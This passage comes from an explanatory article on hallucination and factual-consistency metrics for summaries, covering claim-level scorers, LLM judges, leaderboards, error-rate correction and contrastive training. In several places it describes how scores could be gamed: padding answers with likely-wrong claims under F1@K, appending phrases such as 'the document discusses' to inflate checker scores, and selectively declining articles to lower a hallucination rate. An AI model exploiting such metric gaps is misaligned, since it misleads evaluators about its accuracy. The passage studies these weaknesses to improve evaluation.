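Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to score biographies. Because a sentence can be only partly right, FActScore has a language model break a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then retrieves passages from Wikipedia for each fact, and a model decides whether they support it. The score is the share of facts that are supported. Using human annotation, Min and colleagues found that only 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies had support.

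SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, turning "it opened in 1974" into "Harwick's swimming pool opened in 1974". A language model then writes several search queries and checks whether the results support the claim. VeriScore, which Yixiao Song and colleagues introduced the same year, also searches the web, but it extracts only claims that evidence could verify, leaving out content like opinions and advice.

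The pool summary contains four claims:

- Harwick Council voted to close a swimming pool.
- The pool opened in 1974.
- Tom Hale proposed the closure.
- A new leisure centre will replace the pool.

The article supports two of the four claims. If the council has announced a leisure centre and a search finds the announcement, SAFE and VeriScore would pass three, including one that the summariser added without any basis in the article.

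SAFE and VeriScore also depend on what the search finds. A small town's council minutes may not be online, and VeriScore counts a claim without evidence as unsupported, so a low score can mean that the subject is obscure. Splitting a text into claims doesn't require a search, and checking the claims against the source article instead measures factual consistency.

Let S be the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. Precision is

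P = S/T.

For the pool summary, P is 2/4 = 0.5 against the article. But an answer that makes a single safe claim has a precision of 1/1, which is perfect. To stop very short answers from winning, Wei and colleagues added a form of recall with a fixed target of K supported claims, and combined the two:

R_K = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0.

These four invented answers show how the choice of K affects the ranking:

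| Supported claims S | All claims T | P | R₁₀ | F1@10 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

At K = 10, the answer with 12 supported claims out of 20 scores lower than the one with 8 out of 10. At K = 64 it scores higher, even though it has eight unsupported claims and the other has two. Wei and colleagues reported results at K = 64 and K = 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers for each domain.

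Even at K = 10, the answer with four unsupported claims beats the one with two. Until an answer reaches the target, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K),

so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the answer with 8 supported claims out of 10, that threshold is 40%. A model trained to maximise F1@10 would gain by adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right. Past the target, an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's claims are on average.

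R_K counts supported claims whether or not the reader needed them, so padding can raise it unless the metric also filters for relevance. Like FactCC, metrics that check claims separately miss errors of order. They also don't detect when a text leaves out a fact that changes the meaning of the rest.

### Language models as judges

The remaining approach is to give a language model the source and the text and ask whether the source supports the text. The model can read the whole source, so it can in principle handle the vote and the date. It can judge single claims, sentences or a complete response. Whole-response verdicts are strict but coarse, since a response with one error fails just like a response with ten.

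On the pool summary, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Compares the text with | Unit | How it combines the results | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | single source sentences | sentence | highest value, then average | 0.18 |
| QuestEval | the source | answer to a question | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.55 |
| AlignScore | chunks of the source | sentence | highest value, then average | 0.37 |
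| MiniCheck | the source | claim or sentence | up to the user | 1 of 3 sentences passes |
| FActScore | Wikipedia | short claim | share supported | 3 of 4, if Wikipedia covers the leisure centre |
| SAFE, VeriScore | web search results | short claim | F1@K | 0.43 at K = 10, if the leisure centre is real |
| Whole-response judge | the source | response | share of responses that pass | fails |

The FACTS Grounding benchmark uses judges that score each response as a whole. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 860 public examples and 859 private ones, which it withholds so that developers can't train on them. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to answer only from the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with the same examples but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each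 judge fails a response if any claim that needs support lacks it. The final score averages the two judges' pass rates.

A model could pass such a test by saying almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The judges therefore also decide whether a response properly addresses the request, and an evasive one counts as wrong. Like recall in F1@K, this penalizes responses that say too little, but it doesn't require a target number of claims.

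Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by comparing several models and two prompts on 320 responses that people had rated. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall. The last row shows one of the judges from the first version of the benchmark, with its original prompt.

| Judge | Unsupported responses it caught, of 68 | Supported responses it failed, of 252 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
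|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 76% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 81% | 57% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best ordinary accuracy because it passed nearly every response, and most responses were good. The new judges catch many more of the bad responses, but at least half of the responses they fail are good. Their average pass rate on this set would be 70%, compared with 79% for the human raters, so a FACTS Grounding score is a poor estimate of how often a model is wrong. The scores can still rank models correctly if the judges' mistakes affect all the models about equally, but these counts can't show whether they do.

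Google DeepMind (2025) published results for 15 models in December 2025. This table gives the scores of six of those models as percentages. It also includes their scores on two other parts of the suite, one testing answers from memory and the other testing answers found with a search tool.

| Model | Grounding in a document | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
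| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Only the grounding column measures consistency with a source. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score and was far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests of world knowledge, but it scored five points lower on grounding. That gap is larger than the margin of error, which is about two points on each score. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on grounding but scored less than half as high when answering from memory. Progress on facts about the world evidently doesn't carry over to staying within a document.

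The four best models on grounding all come from Google and OpenAI, whose models are also the judges. Language models tend to favour their own outputs, and Cheng and colleagues used two judges to reduce that bias. Averaging the two judges' scores can't remove it, because both companies have models in the ranking. The bias doesn't explain the whole order, though, since OpenAI's o3 has the lowest score in the table.

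### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a hallucination leaderboard that uses its own trained checker, HHEM, as the judge instead of a general model. Each language model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

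The current version of the leaderboard appeared just after Gemini 3 Pro came out. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher on long articles and on technical ones.

Vectara instructs models not to infer anything or use their own knowledge, which could partly explain why a small, cheap model beats much stronger ones. A model with more knowledge has more to add, and the "out-dependent" additions that Ding and colleagues found in GPT-5's summaries would break that rule even when they are true. But Vectara doesn't divide the flagged summaries by type of error, so some may simply be wrong, and others may be correct summaries that HHEM misjudged.

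Refusals also affect the rate. Vectara excludes any article that a model declines to summarise, whereas FACTS Grounding would count an evasive answer as a failure. Vectara reports the answer rate separately and limits its chart of the best 25 models to those that answered at least 95% of the time. A model could still qualify and lower its rate by about five points if it declined exactly the 5% of articles it would have got wrong.

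Vectara's researchers also built a model judge, FaithJudge, because they saw limitations in existing detectors. FaithJudge assesses a response using examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' responses to the same article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the method and reports that these examples substantially improve automatic evaluation. People must first annotate several responses to every article in the test, which limits where the method can be used.

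## Where consistency scores mislead

Agreement with human labels on a benchmark is not enough to show that a consistency metric measures support. People usually rely on that agreement to justify using the metric to rank systems and estimate how often each one makes unsupported statements. FactCC, an early checker, correlated only weakly with other researchers' annotations. Newer checkers agree with people much better, but they can agree for the wrong reasons, and even a fairly accurate checker can give a badly wrong error rate.

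### Surface cues

A summary is usually consistent with its source if it copies the wording and usually inconsistent if it is full of new names, so a checker could match human labels fairly well just by measuring shared wording. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how much six metrics depend on such cues. The metrics were QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a trained model that scores a text by answering yes-or-no questions about it) and GPT-4o-mini prompted for a rating.

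To test six consistency metrics, researchers first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the proportion of new words. They classed summaries as "easy" if the network labelled them correctly with reasonable confidence, "hard" if it labelled them wrongly with reasonable confidence, and "medium" if its confidence was low. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. Performance dropped sharply for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

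Some of this drop would occur even with a metric that didn't rely on surface cues. If an annotator wrongly labels a copied sentence as inconsistent, the network will confidently predict the opposite label, and the sentence will end up in the hard group. A perfect metric would then be marked wrong for scoring that sentence as consistent.

A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that annotators had marked as inconsistent and minimally corrected. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways that should preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing or simplifying. A good metric's score should rise for the correction and stay the same for the rewrite.

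QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully when annotators corrected an error. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to rewrites that expressed the same meaning with a negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". The trained metrics and SummaC-Conv also gave much higher scores when the rewrite added an irrelevant sentence from the source, often raising the score as much as a correction did. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently separated corrections from harmless edits.

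The source supports the added sentence, so the addition is less serious than it sounds. It should raise a score that averages over sentences, even though the error is still there.

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for phrases that would raise scores without adding content. They searched each metric's highest-scoring summaries for characteristic word pairs and found the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote sentences asserting that the summary agrees with the document. Appending these phrases raised the scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. Correcting a factual error raises scores by about as much, and the difference between summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller ones is often less.

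The table shows four examples selected for illustration, so the effects are larger than average. The last column is the mean of the scores for the claim and the phrase.

| Metric | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim plus phrase | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

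For MiniCheck and UniEval, averaging explains the whole rise in score. The phrase contains almost no claims, so it scores high and raises the average. Scoring a summary by its worst sentence would prevent the rise for these two metrics. In the AlignScore and SummaC-Conv examples, the rise is larger than averaging alone would produce.

Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that these inputs are unnatural, and that one might not expect a metric to handle text it wasn't built for. They reply that people present these metrics as suitable for any document and summary. The experiment is weak evidence that scores mislead on ordinary summaries, since few of those end with a sentence fragment. The result is more worrying if someone trains a model to raise the score, because the model could learn to add similar phrases without anyone looking for them.

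### Knowledge in place of the source

Appending the phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, but its scores can reflect information from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs factual claims from Wikipedia with false versions and provides altered articles that support the false versions. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was an ordinary article and in 3.1% when it was an altered one. In the latter cases, it gave the higher score to a true claim that the source contradicted. The average difference between its scores for supported and unsupported claims was also smaller with altered articles.

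An error rate of 3% is low, and most sources don't contradict well-known facts. The problem matters more for fiction, for documents containing misinformation, and for facts that have changed since the judge's training. True additions may also be harder for a judge to catch than the claims in this experiment, because the source omits them rather than contradicting them. Many of the uncertain sentences Ding and colleagues found in GPT-5's summaries were true additions. The ConflictBank experiment doesn't measure how often a judge accepts them.

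### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A checker that measures support on one benchmark may behave differently on other texts. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran five checkers on the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, counting the four parts of one dataset separately for a total of 14. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, about 77%, but often flagged different claims. On five of the 14 datasets, the two checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

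Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but make different kinds of errors. On ExpertQA, a dataset of long answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% of the supported claims and caught 67% of the unsupported ones. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would flag more claims as unsupported in a mostly correct set of answers.

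The next table shows the effect on six models' dialogue summaries in the TofuEval-MediaSum dataset. Each range runs from the lowest rate among the models to the highest.

| | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | | 69% | 72% | 69% |
| Sentences with an error | 19–20% | 6–13% | 15–19% | 30–36% |
| Summaries with an error | 38–49% | 19–27% | 30–40% | 59–79% |

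GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo reports too few errors and MiniCheck-RoBERTa too many. The gap between their results grows when a single wrong sentence makes the whole summary count as wrong, because a checker has more chances to miss an error or raise a false alarm in a longer summary. A developer using GPT-4-turbo might conclude that the summarization models had little left to improve, while one using MiniCheck-RoBERTa might conclude that most of their summaries were bad.

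Checkers rank systems more reliably than they estimate error rates. On the six datasets where Godbole and Jia compared the error rates of six systems, GPT-4-turbo's estimates had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human figures, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's had 0.90. These checkers can therefore separate very good systems from very bad ones, but they have more trouble with systems that are close. Across eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo was wrong about whether two systems differed significantly for 26% of pairs, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was wrong for 20%. In these cases, the checkers either found a difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels did show. Neither checker found a significant difference in the wrong direction.

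A checker can also treat two systems differently on the same task. In one part of the dataset RAGTruth, models answered questions from web passages. Human annotators found errors in 0.6% of GPT-4's claims, 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's and 8.4% of Mistral-7B's. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 4.3%, 26.2% and 23.9%, ranking Llama below Mistral. If the labels are accurate, as Godbole and Jia assume, the checker rejected at least 23% of Llama's supported claims, even if it caught every real error. It rejected at most 4.3% of GPT-4's, so it was more than five times as likely to reject a supported claim if Llama had written it. However, annotators may have overlooked some of Llama's errors.

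Differences in wording could cause some of this. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their consecutive word pairs also appear in the source. The checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap in summaries and long answers, and they were more likely to reject supported claims when overlap was low. A model that copies therefore has an advantage over one that paraphrases, even if both make the same number of errors.

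### Long documents

Checkers that read the source in chunks, as AlignScore does, are also biased against claims whose evidence is scattered across a long document. To isolate the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on chunks of about 500 words. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 84% of the supported claims when given a long source whole, but only 63% when given chunks. Chunking made it reject more claims of both kinds, so the share of unsupported claims it caught also rose, from 87% to 91%.

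In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) studied six metrics on science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and collections of computer science papers. The sources averaged between 5,200 and 16,000 tokens. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and their neighbours, then used the metric to score the summary sentence against each passage. They averaged the highest score for each sentence over the summary.

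The number of neighbours had a large effect on some metrics. These are average scores for the same court summaries with zero, one or two extra sentences on each side:

| Metric | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Changing how evidence is retrieved raises AlignScore's average by 28 points on the same summaries, so two papers that use AlignScore on long documents could report very different results for that reason alone. The metrics also disagree about how good the summaries are. Their scores have no common scale, so 0.84 from UniEval and 0.34 from SummaC-Conv don't mean that 84% or 34% of the sentences are supported.

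Mujahid and colleagues also applied seven kinds of edit meant to preserve meaning, following Ramprasad and Wallace. MiniCheck and UniEval scores were relatively stable, though both metrics had trouble with equivalent negations. AlignScore's scores dropped considerably for several kinds of edit to the court summaries. GPT-4o wrote the edits and no human checked them, so some drops may reflect real errors it introduced.

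In the stories and court judgments, sentences that resembled many parts of the source tended to get lower scores. Mujahid and colleagues infer that metrics are less reliable for claims that condense a lot of material. That is plausible, given the results for chunked documents, but they had no human labels for these sentences, and the scores may also be lower because broad claims are wrong more often. Among the computer science papers, the pattern reversed for many metrics, perhaps because several papers stated the same thing.

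A judge that can read the whole document avoids chunking, but the document's length can still cause other problems. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that the scores of language model judges also depend on the order of the material in the source.

The kind of model that wrote the summary matters too. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, compared 11 checkers on human-annotated summaries of long documents. On the dataset UniSumEval, they separated summaries by older models (BART and T5), by open language models such as Mistral-7B, and by proprietary ones such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude 2.1. The table gives the correlation between four of the checkers and the human scores:

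| Checker | Older models | Open language models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Gemini was the only one of the 11 with a statistically significant correlation for the proprietary models. When nearly all summaries are nearly perfect, their consistency varies little, so the correlation would fall even if the checker judged individual sentences just as well. Whatever the cause, these scores were almost useless for deciding which of the best models' summaries were more consistent. An average correlation over all the summaries would have hidden this.

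### Cases on which detectors disagree

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) concentrated on summaries that are hard to judge. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and HHEM, on summaries by ten language models from Vectara's leaderboard. They kept articles for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, then labelled the summaries, and 660 remained in the final benchmark.

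GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy of the 12 detectors tested, at 58%, and most of the others were close to the 50% of a random guess. The way the summaries were selected explains part of this result. If five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one must be wrong, so their accuracy on such cases can't be very high. But the MiniCheck models weren't used to select the summaries, and they scored only 50% to 55%. These scores apply to difficult cases and are a poor estimate of a detector's accuracy on ordinary summaries.

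People also found the cases hard to judge. When annotators first worked independently, agreement could be as low as zero on a scale where 1 is perfect. After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.75 for separating consistent summaries from those with clearly unwanted content, but only 0.58 when they also had to identify questionable ones. Some of these summaries may have no clear right answer for a detector to find.

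Better judges can score well above 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that FaithJudge, using o3-mini with high reasoning effort, reaches 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, though it also uses human annotations on the same articles.

### From accuracy to an error rate

A checker can be right most of the time and still give a useless estimate of how often a model is wrong. Let e be the share of texts that contain an error, s the share of those texts that the checker flags, and f the share of consistent texts that it flags by mistake. The total share it flags is

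q = e × s + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the checker is right 75% of the time on both kinds of text, so that s = 0.75 and f = 0.25. This is close to the best average balanced accuracy in Godbole and Jia's comparison. If 5% of a model's texts contain an error, the checker flags

q = 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.275,

or 27.5% of them. Only 3.75 points of that come from real errors, so 13.6% of the flags are right. The table compares this model with one that makes half as many errors, and with one that makes just as many but words its texts in a way that triggers fewer false alarms.

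| | True error rate e | False alarm rate f | Flagged share q | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 25% | 27.5% | 13.6% |
| Half the errors | 2.5% | 25% | 26.25% | 7.1% |
| Same errors, safer wording | 5% | 20% | 22.75% | 16.5% |

Halving the errors lowers the flagged share by only 1.25 points. With separate samples of 1,000 texts from each model, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so this improvement would usually be too small to detect. Safer wording lowers the flagged share by 4.75 points without removing any errors. A method that makes a summariser copy more could therefore easily look better than one that makes it more accurate.

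False alarms dominate because consistent texts are far more common than inconsistent ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the same effect when language models label posts that break a platform's rules. As violations become rarer, the false alarm rate becomes the main source of bias in the estimated prevalence, and the share of violations caught matters much less.

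Zhong and Litman's sentence-level results are a real example of this. Annotators found errors in 392 of 5,299 sentences, or 7.4%. FineSurE, which prompts a language model to look for errors and explain its verdicts, flagged 1,129 sentences. Its published results for each type of error imply that about 285 of these contained errors and 844 were correct. It therefore caught 73% of the sentences with errors and accepted 83% of the correct ones, which is better than in the invented example, but three quarters of its flags were still wrong. Using the share of flagged sentences as the error rate would have given 21% instead of 7.4%.

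### Correcting the estimate

If s and f are known, one can solve the equation for the true error rate:

e = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.275 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) gives 5%, and the improved model's 26.25% gives 2.5%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language model judges, estimating s and f from human labels on a calibration set, and reporting a confidence interval.

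The correction is very sensitive to mistakes in f. If the true value is 25% but the calibration set gives 23%, the estimated error rate is 8.7% instead of 5%. If the calibration set gives 27%, the estimate is 1.0%. Estimating f to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 consistent labelled texts, or roughly 1,900 labelled texts in all. But counting the errors in 1,900 labelled texts from the model would already estimate the 5% error rate to within about one point. The correction saves work only if the same calibration set can be used for several models.

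This requires s and f to be the same for each model, and the RAGTruth results suggest that they often aren't. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when they differ. The formula's denominator contains s − f, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, any mismatch in calibration therefore has a large effect on the result. A balanced accuracy of 75% corresponds to a J of 0.5.

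In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model's answers and varied for the other's. When the two values differed by 0.3, correcting both models' scores with the same calibration set gave a worse comparison than using the raw scores. Fiedler also tested how well judges recognised correct answers to exam questions, rather than support from a source. On biology questions, J was 0.09 or 0.18 for the answers of Gemma 3 12B, depending on the judge, and 0.38 or 0.53 for those of Qwen 2.5 7B. In the case study, using the same correction for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, which requires people to label some texts from each.

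Godbole and Jia tried the formula on consistency checking. They estimated s and f for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B from one model's texts in RAGTruth, then used them to correct the error rates the checker gave for five other models. They also tried changing the score below which the checker flags a claim. The table shows how far the estimates were from the human figures, in percentage points, averaged over the choice of model used to estimate s and f.

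| Texts | No correction | Formula | Cut-off chosen to match the error rate | Cut-off chosen for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers from web passages | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four datasets. It did worst when the calibration model made very few errors. GPT-3.5-turbo had errors in only 0.8% of its claims on CNN/DailyMail, too few to show how well the checker catches them. Calibrating on its texts raised the estimates' average error from 4.5 points to 65.6. Calibrating on Llama-2-13B, which had errors in 9.6% of its claims, lowered the average error from 3.5 points to 1.8.

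On all four datasets, the best cut-off was the one that made the share of flagged claims match the calibration model's true error rate. The checker's false alarms and missed errors then cancel out. For example, if 5% of claims are wrong and the checker catches half of them, the two cancel only if it rejects 2.6% of the correct claims. Choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy instead made the estimates worse on every dataset, because balanced accuracy gives a few unsupported claims as much weight as many supported ones. The checker that tops a benchmark may therefore need a different cut-off to measure error rates.

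Godbole and Jia advise researchers to check a metric's verdicts by hand on texts from both systems when reporting that one hallucinates less than the other. The same applies when comparing a single model before and after training. If training changes how closely the model follows the source's wording, s and f may change too, and researchers can't tell whether they did from human labels collected before training.

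## Contrastive losses with deliberately wrong summaries

Cross-entropy training gives a summariser only texts to imitate. A contrastive objective also uses negative samples, which are texts that contain errors, and adds a loss term that separates them from the good texts. That term can act on the probabilities the model assigns to words or on its vector representation of a text. The choice matters because most words in a wrong summary are correct.

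### Lowering the probability of wrong text

Unlikelihood training acts on the probabilities. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. For each unwanted word, such as one that continues a repeated phrase, they added a penalty of

−ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to that word. The penalty is close to zero for an improbable word and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

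Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the penalty to whole sentences. They took pairs of dialogue sentences labelled for entailment, trained normally on the entailed and neutral ones, and penalised every word of the contradictory ones. This raised the share of test pairs in which their model preferred a neutral reply to a contradictory one from 18% to 78%, with little change in how well it predicted ordinary dialogue. The test sentences were already written, so the results don't show how often the model contradicts itself when it writes its own. For summaries, the method would also need to penalise neutral claims, because they count as unsupported.

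Cao and Wang tried the same penalty on summaries, as a comparison for their own method, and it has an obvious drawback there. Suppose a reference begins "A 'rare' short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire", and the negative sample is identical except that it says "Bettisfield". Up to the place name the two texts are the same, and so are the model's predictions. Cross-entropy raises the probability of "owl" because the word is in the reference, and the penalty lowers it because the word is in the negative. With the two losses weighted equally, as Cao and Wang weighted them, the combined loss for "owl" is

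−ln p − ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5. After "short-eared", the probability of "owl" should be close to 1.

The penalty is also largest on the words that should be penalized least. If the model gives "owl" a probability of 0.9 and "Bettisfield" a probability of 0.05, the penalties are 2.30 and 0.05. Any probability "owl" loses goes to other words, and the penalty does not ensure that those are correct.

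### CLIFF's loss

CLIFF instead applies the contrast to representations. It compares correct summaries with each other and with wrong ones, so it needs at least two correct summaries per article, but most datasets supply only one. Cao and Wang made the second by translating the reference into German and back. They kept the paraphrase only if it introduced no new names and left quotations intact. This gave them 182,114 paraphrases for XSum's 204,045 training articles, but only 91,468 for the 287,227 in CNN/DailyMail.

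The summariser reads the article, and its decoder, the part that writes the summary, then processes each correct and incorrect summary in turn. The decoder's last layer produces one vector per token. CLIFF averages these vectors and passes the average through a small extra network, which gives a single vector h for the summary. For a correct summary i and its correct partner j, the loss is

ℓ = −ln [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(hᵢ, hₖ)/τ) ].

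Here sim is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the sum covers the partner and all the negatives. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and Cao and Wang set it to 1.

Suppose a reference has a similarity of 0.9 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a single negative. The loss is then

−ln [ e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.7) ] ≈ 0.60.

If training moves the negative to a similarity of 0, the loss falls to

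−ln [ e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0) ] ≈ 0.34.

The loss never reaches zero at this temperature. Even with the paraphrase at 1 and the negative at −1 it is 0.13, so some pressure to separate them always remains. In practice each article comes with four or five negatives. The full objective adds this term to the ordinary loss with equal weight:

L = L(cross-entropy) + L(contrastive).

CLIFF's contrastive term contains no word probabilities, so it doesn't require a lower probability for "owl". It affects the model's writing only indirectly, by changing the decoder vectors that also determine the next word. DPO, a preference method, instead works on the probabilities of whole responses. In principle, a model could satisfy CLIFF's contrastive term by learning to recognise wrong summaries without writing fewer of them.

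The extra network makes that easier, since it isn't used to write the summaries and could do much of the separating by itself. But when Cao and Wang removed it, BART's QuestEval scores on XSum fell slightly with all three kinds of negatives they tested this way, and variants without the network produced more nonsensical and repetitive text.

### Making the wrong summaries

FactCC's synthetic errors were easy to spot, so Cao and Wang looked for negatives closer to what summarisers actually write. These are their methods, applied to the owl:

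| Method | How it works | Part of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replaces a name with another of the same type from the article | "found emaciated in Bettisfield" |
| Mask and fill, names | BART fills in a blanked-out name without seeing the article | "found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire" |
| Mask and fill, relations | The same, with two related phrases blanked out | "found dead in London" |
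| Regeneration, names | A summariser reads the article and the reference up to a name, then continues | "found emaciated in Nottinghamshire is now at a wildlife centre" |
| Regeneration, relations | The same, stopping before one of two related phrases | "found in the grounds of a former coal mine" |
| Low-confidence output | Keeps a system's own summary if it was unsure of a name or number | "An injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire" |

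Entity swaps imitate intrinsic errors, and filling blanks without seeing the article produces mostly extrinsic ones. Text written without the article can drift off topic, which makes it easy to reject. The low-confidence summaries contain a model's own mistakes.

Nobody checked that each negative was wrong. The filters for the mask-and-fill and regeneration methods require only a name or relation that is new to both the article and the reference. The low-confidence method keeps a summary if the first token of any name or number had a probability below 0.21. As a test for real errors, that threshold had an F1 score of 0.74 on XSum but only 0.40 on CNN/DailyMail, so many of the "wrong" CNN/DailyMail summaries may have been correct. The threshold also misses additions to which the model gave a high probability, such as "Wayne" in the Wayne Rooney summary.

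The positives are not all correct either, since CLIFF uses every XSum reference as a positive, including the many with unsupported words. *FactPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022) edits the references first. For example, it can cut the first name from a reference that contains "Mikel Arteta" when the article has only "Arteta". Its contrastive term pulls the summary's vector towards the article's vector instead of another summary's, which is closer to the definition of consistency.

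FactPEGASUS beat earlier methods on XSum by more than 34% in FactCC score, and human judges also found its summaries more factual. But Wan and Bansal had used FactCC to choose sentences for pretraining, so part of the FactCC gain may come from the model learning to write summaries that score well on FactCC.

### Results on news summaries

The next table gives some of Cao and Wang's results for BART. "Other articles" means the negatives were the summaries of other articles in the same training batch.

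| Training | Negatives | XSum QuestEval | XSum FactCC | CNN/DailyMail QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 33.09 | 23.92 | 50.94 | 49.07 |
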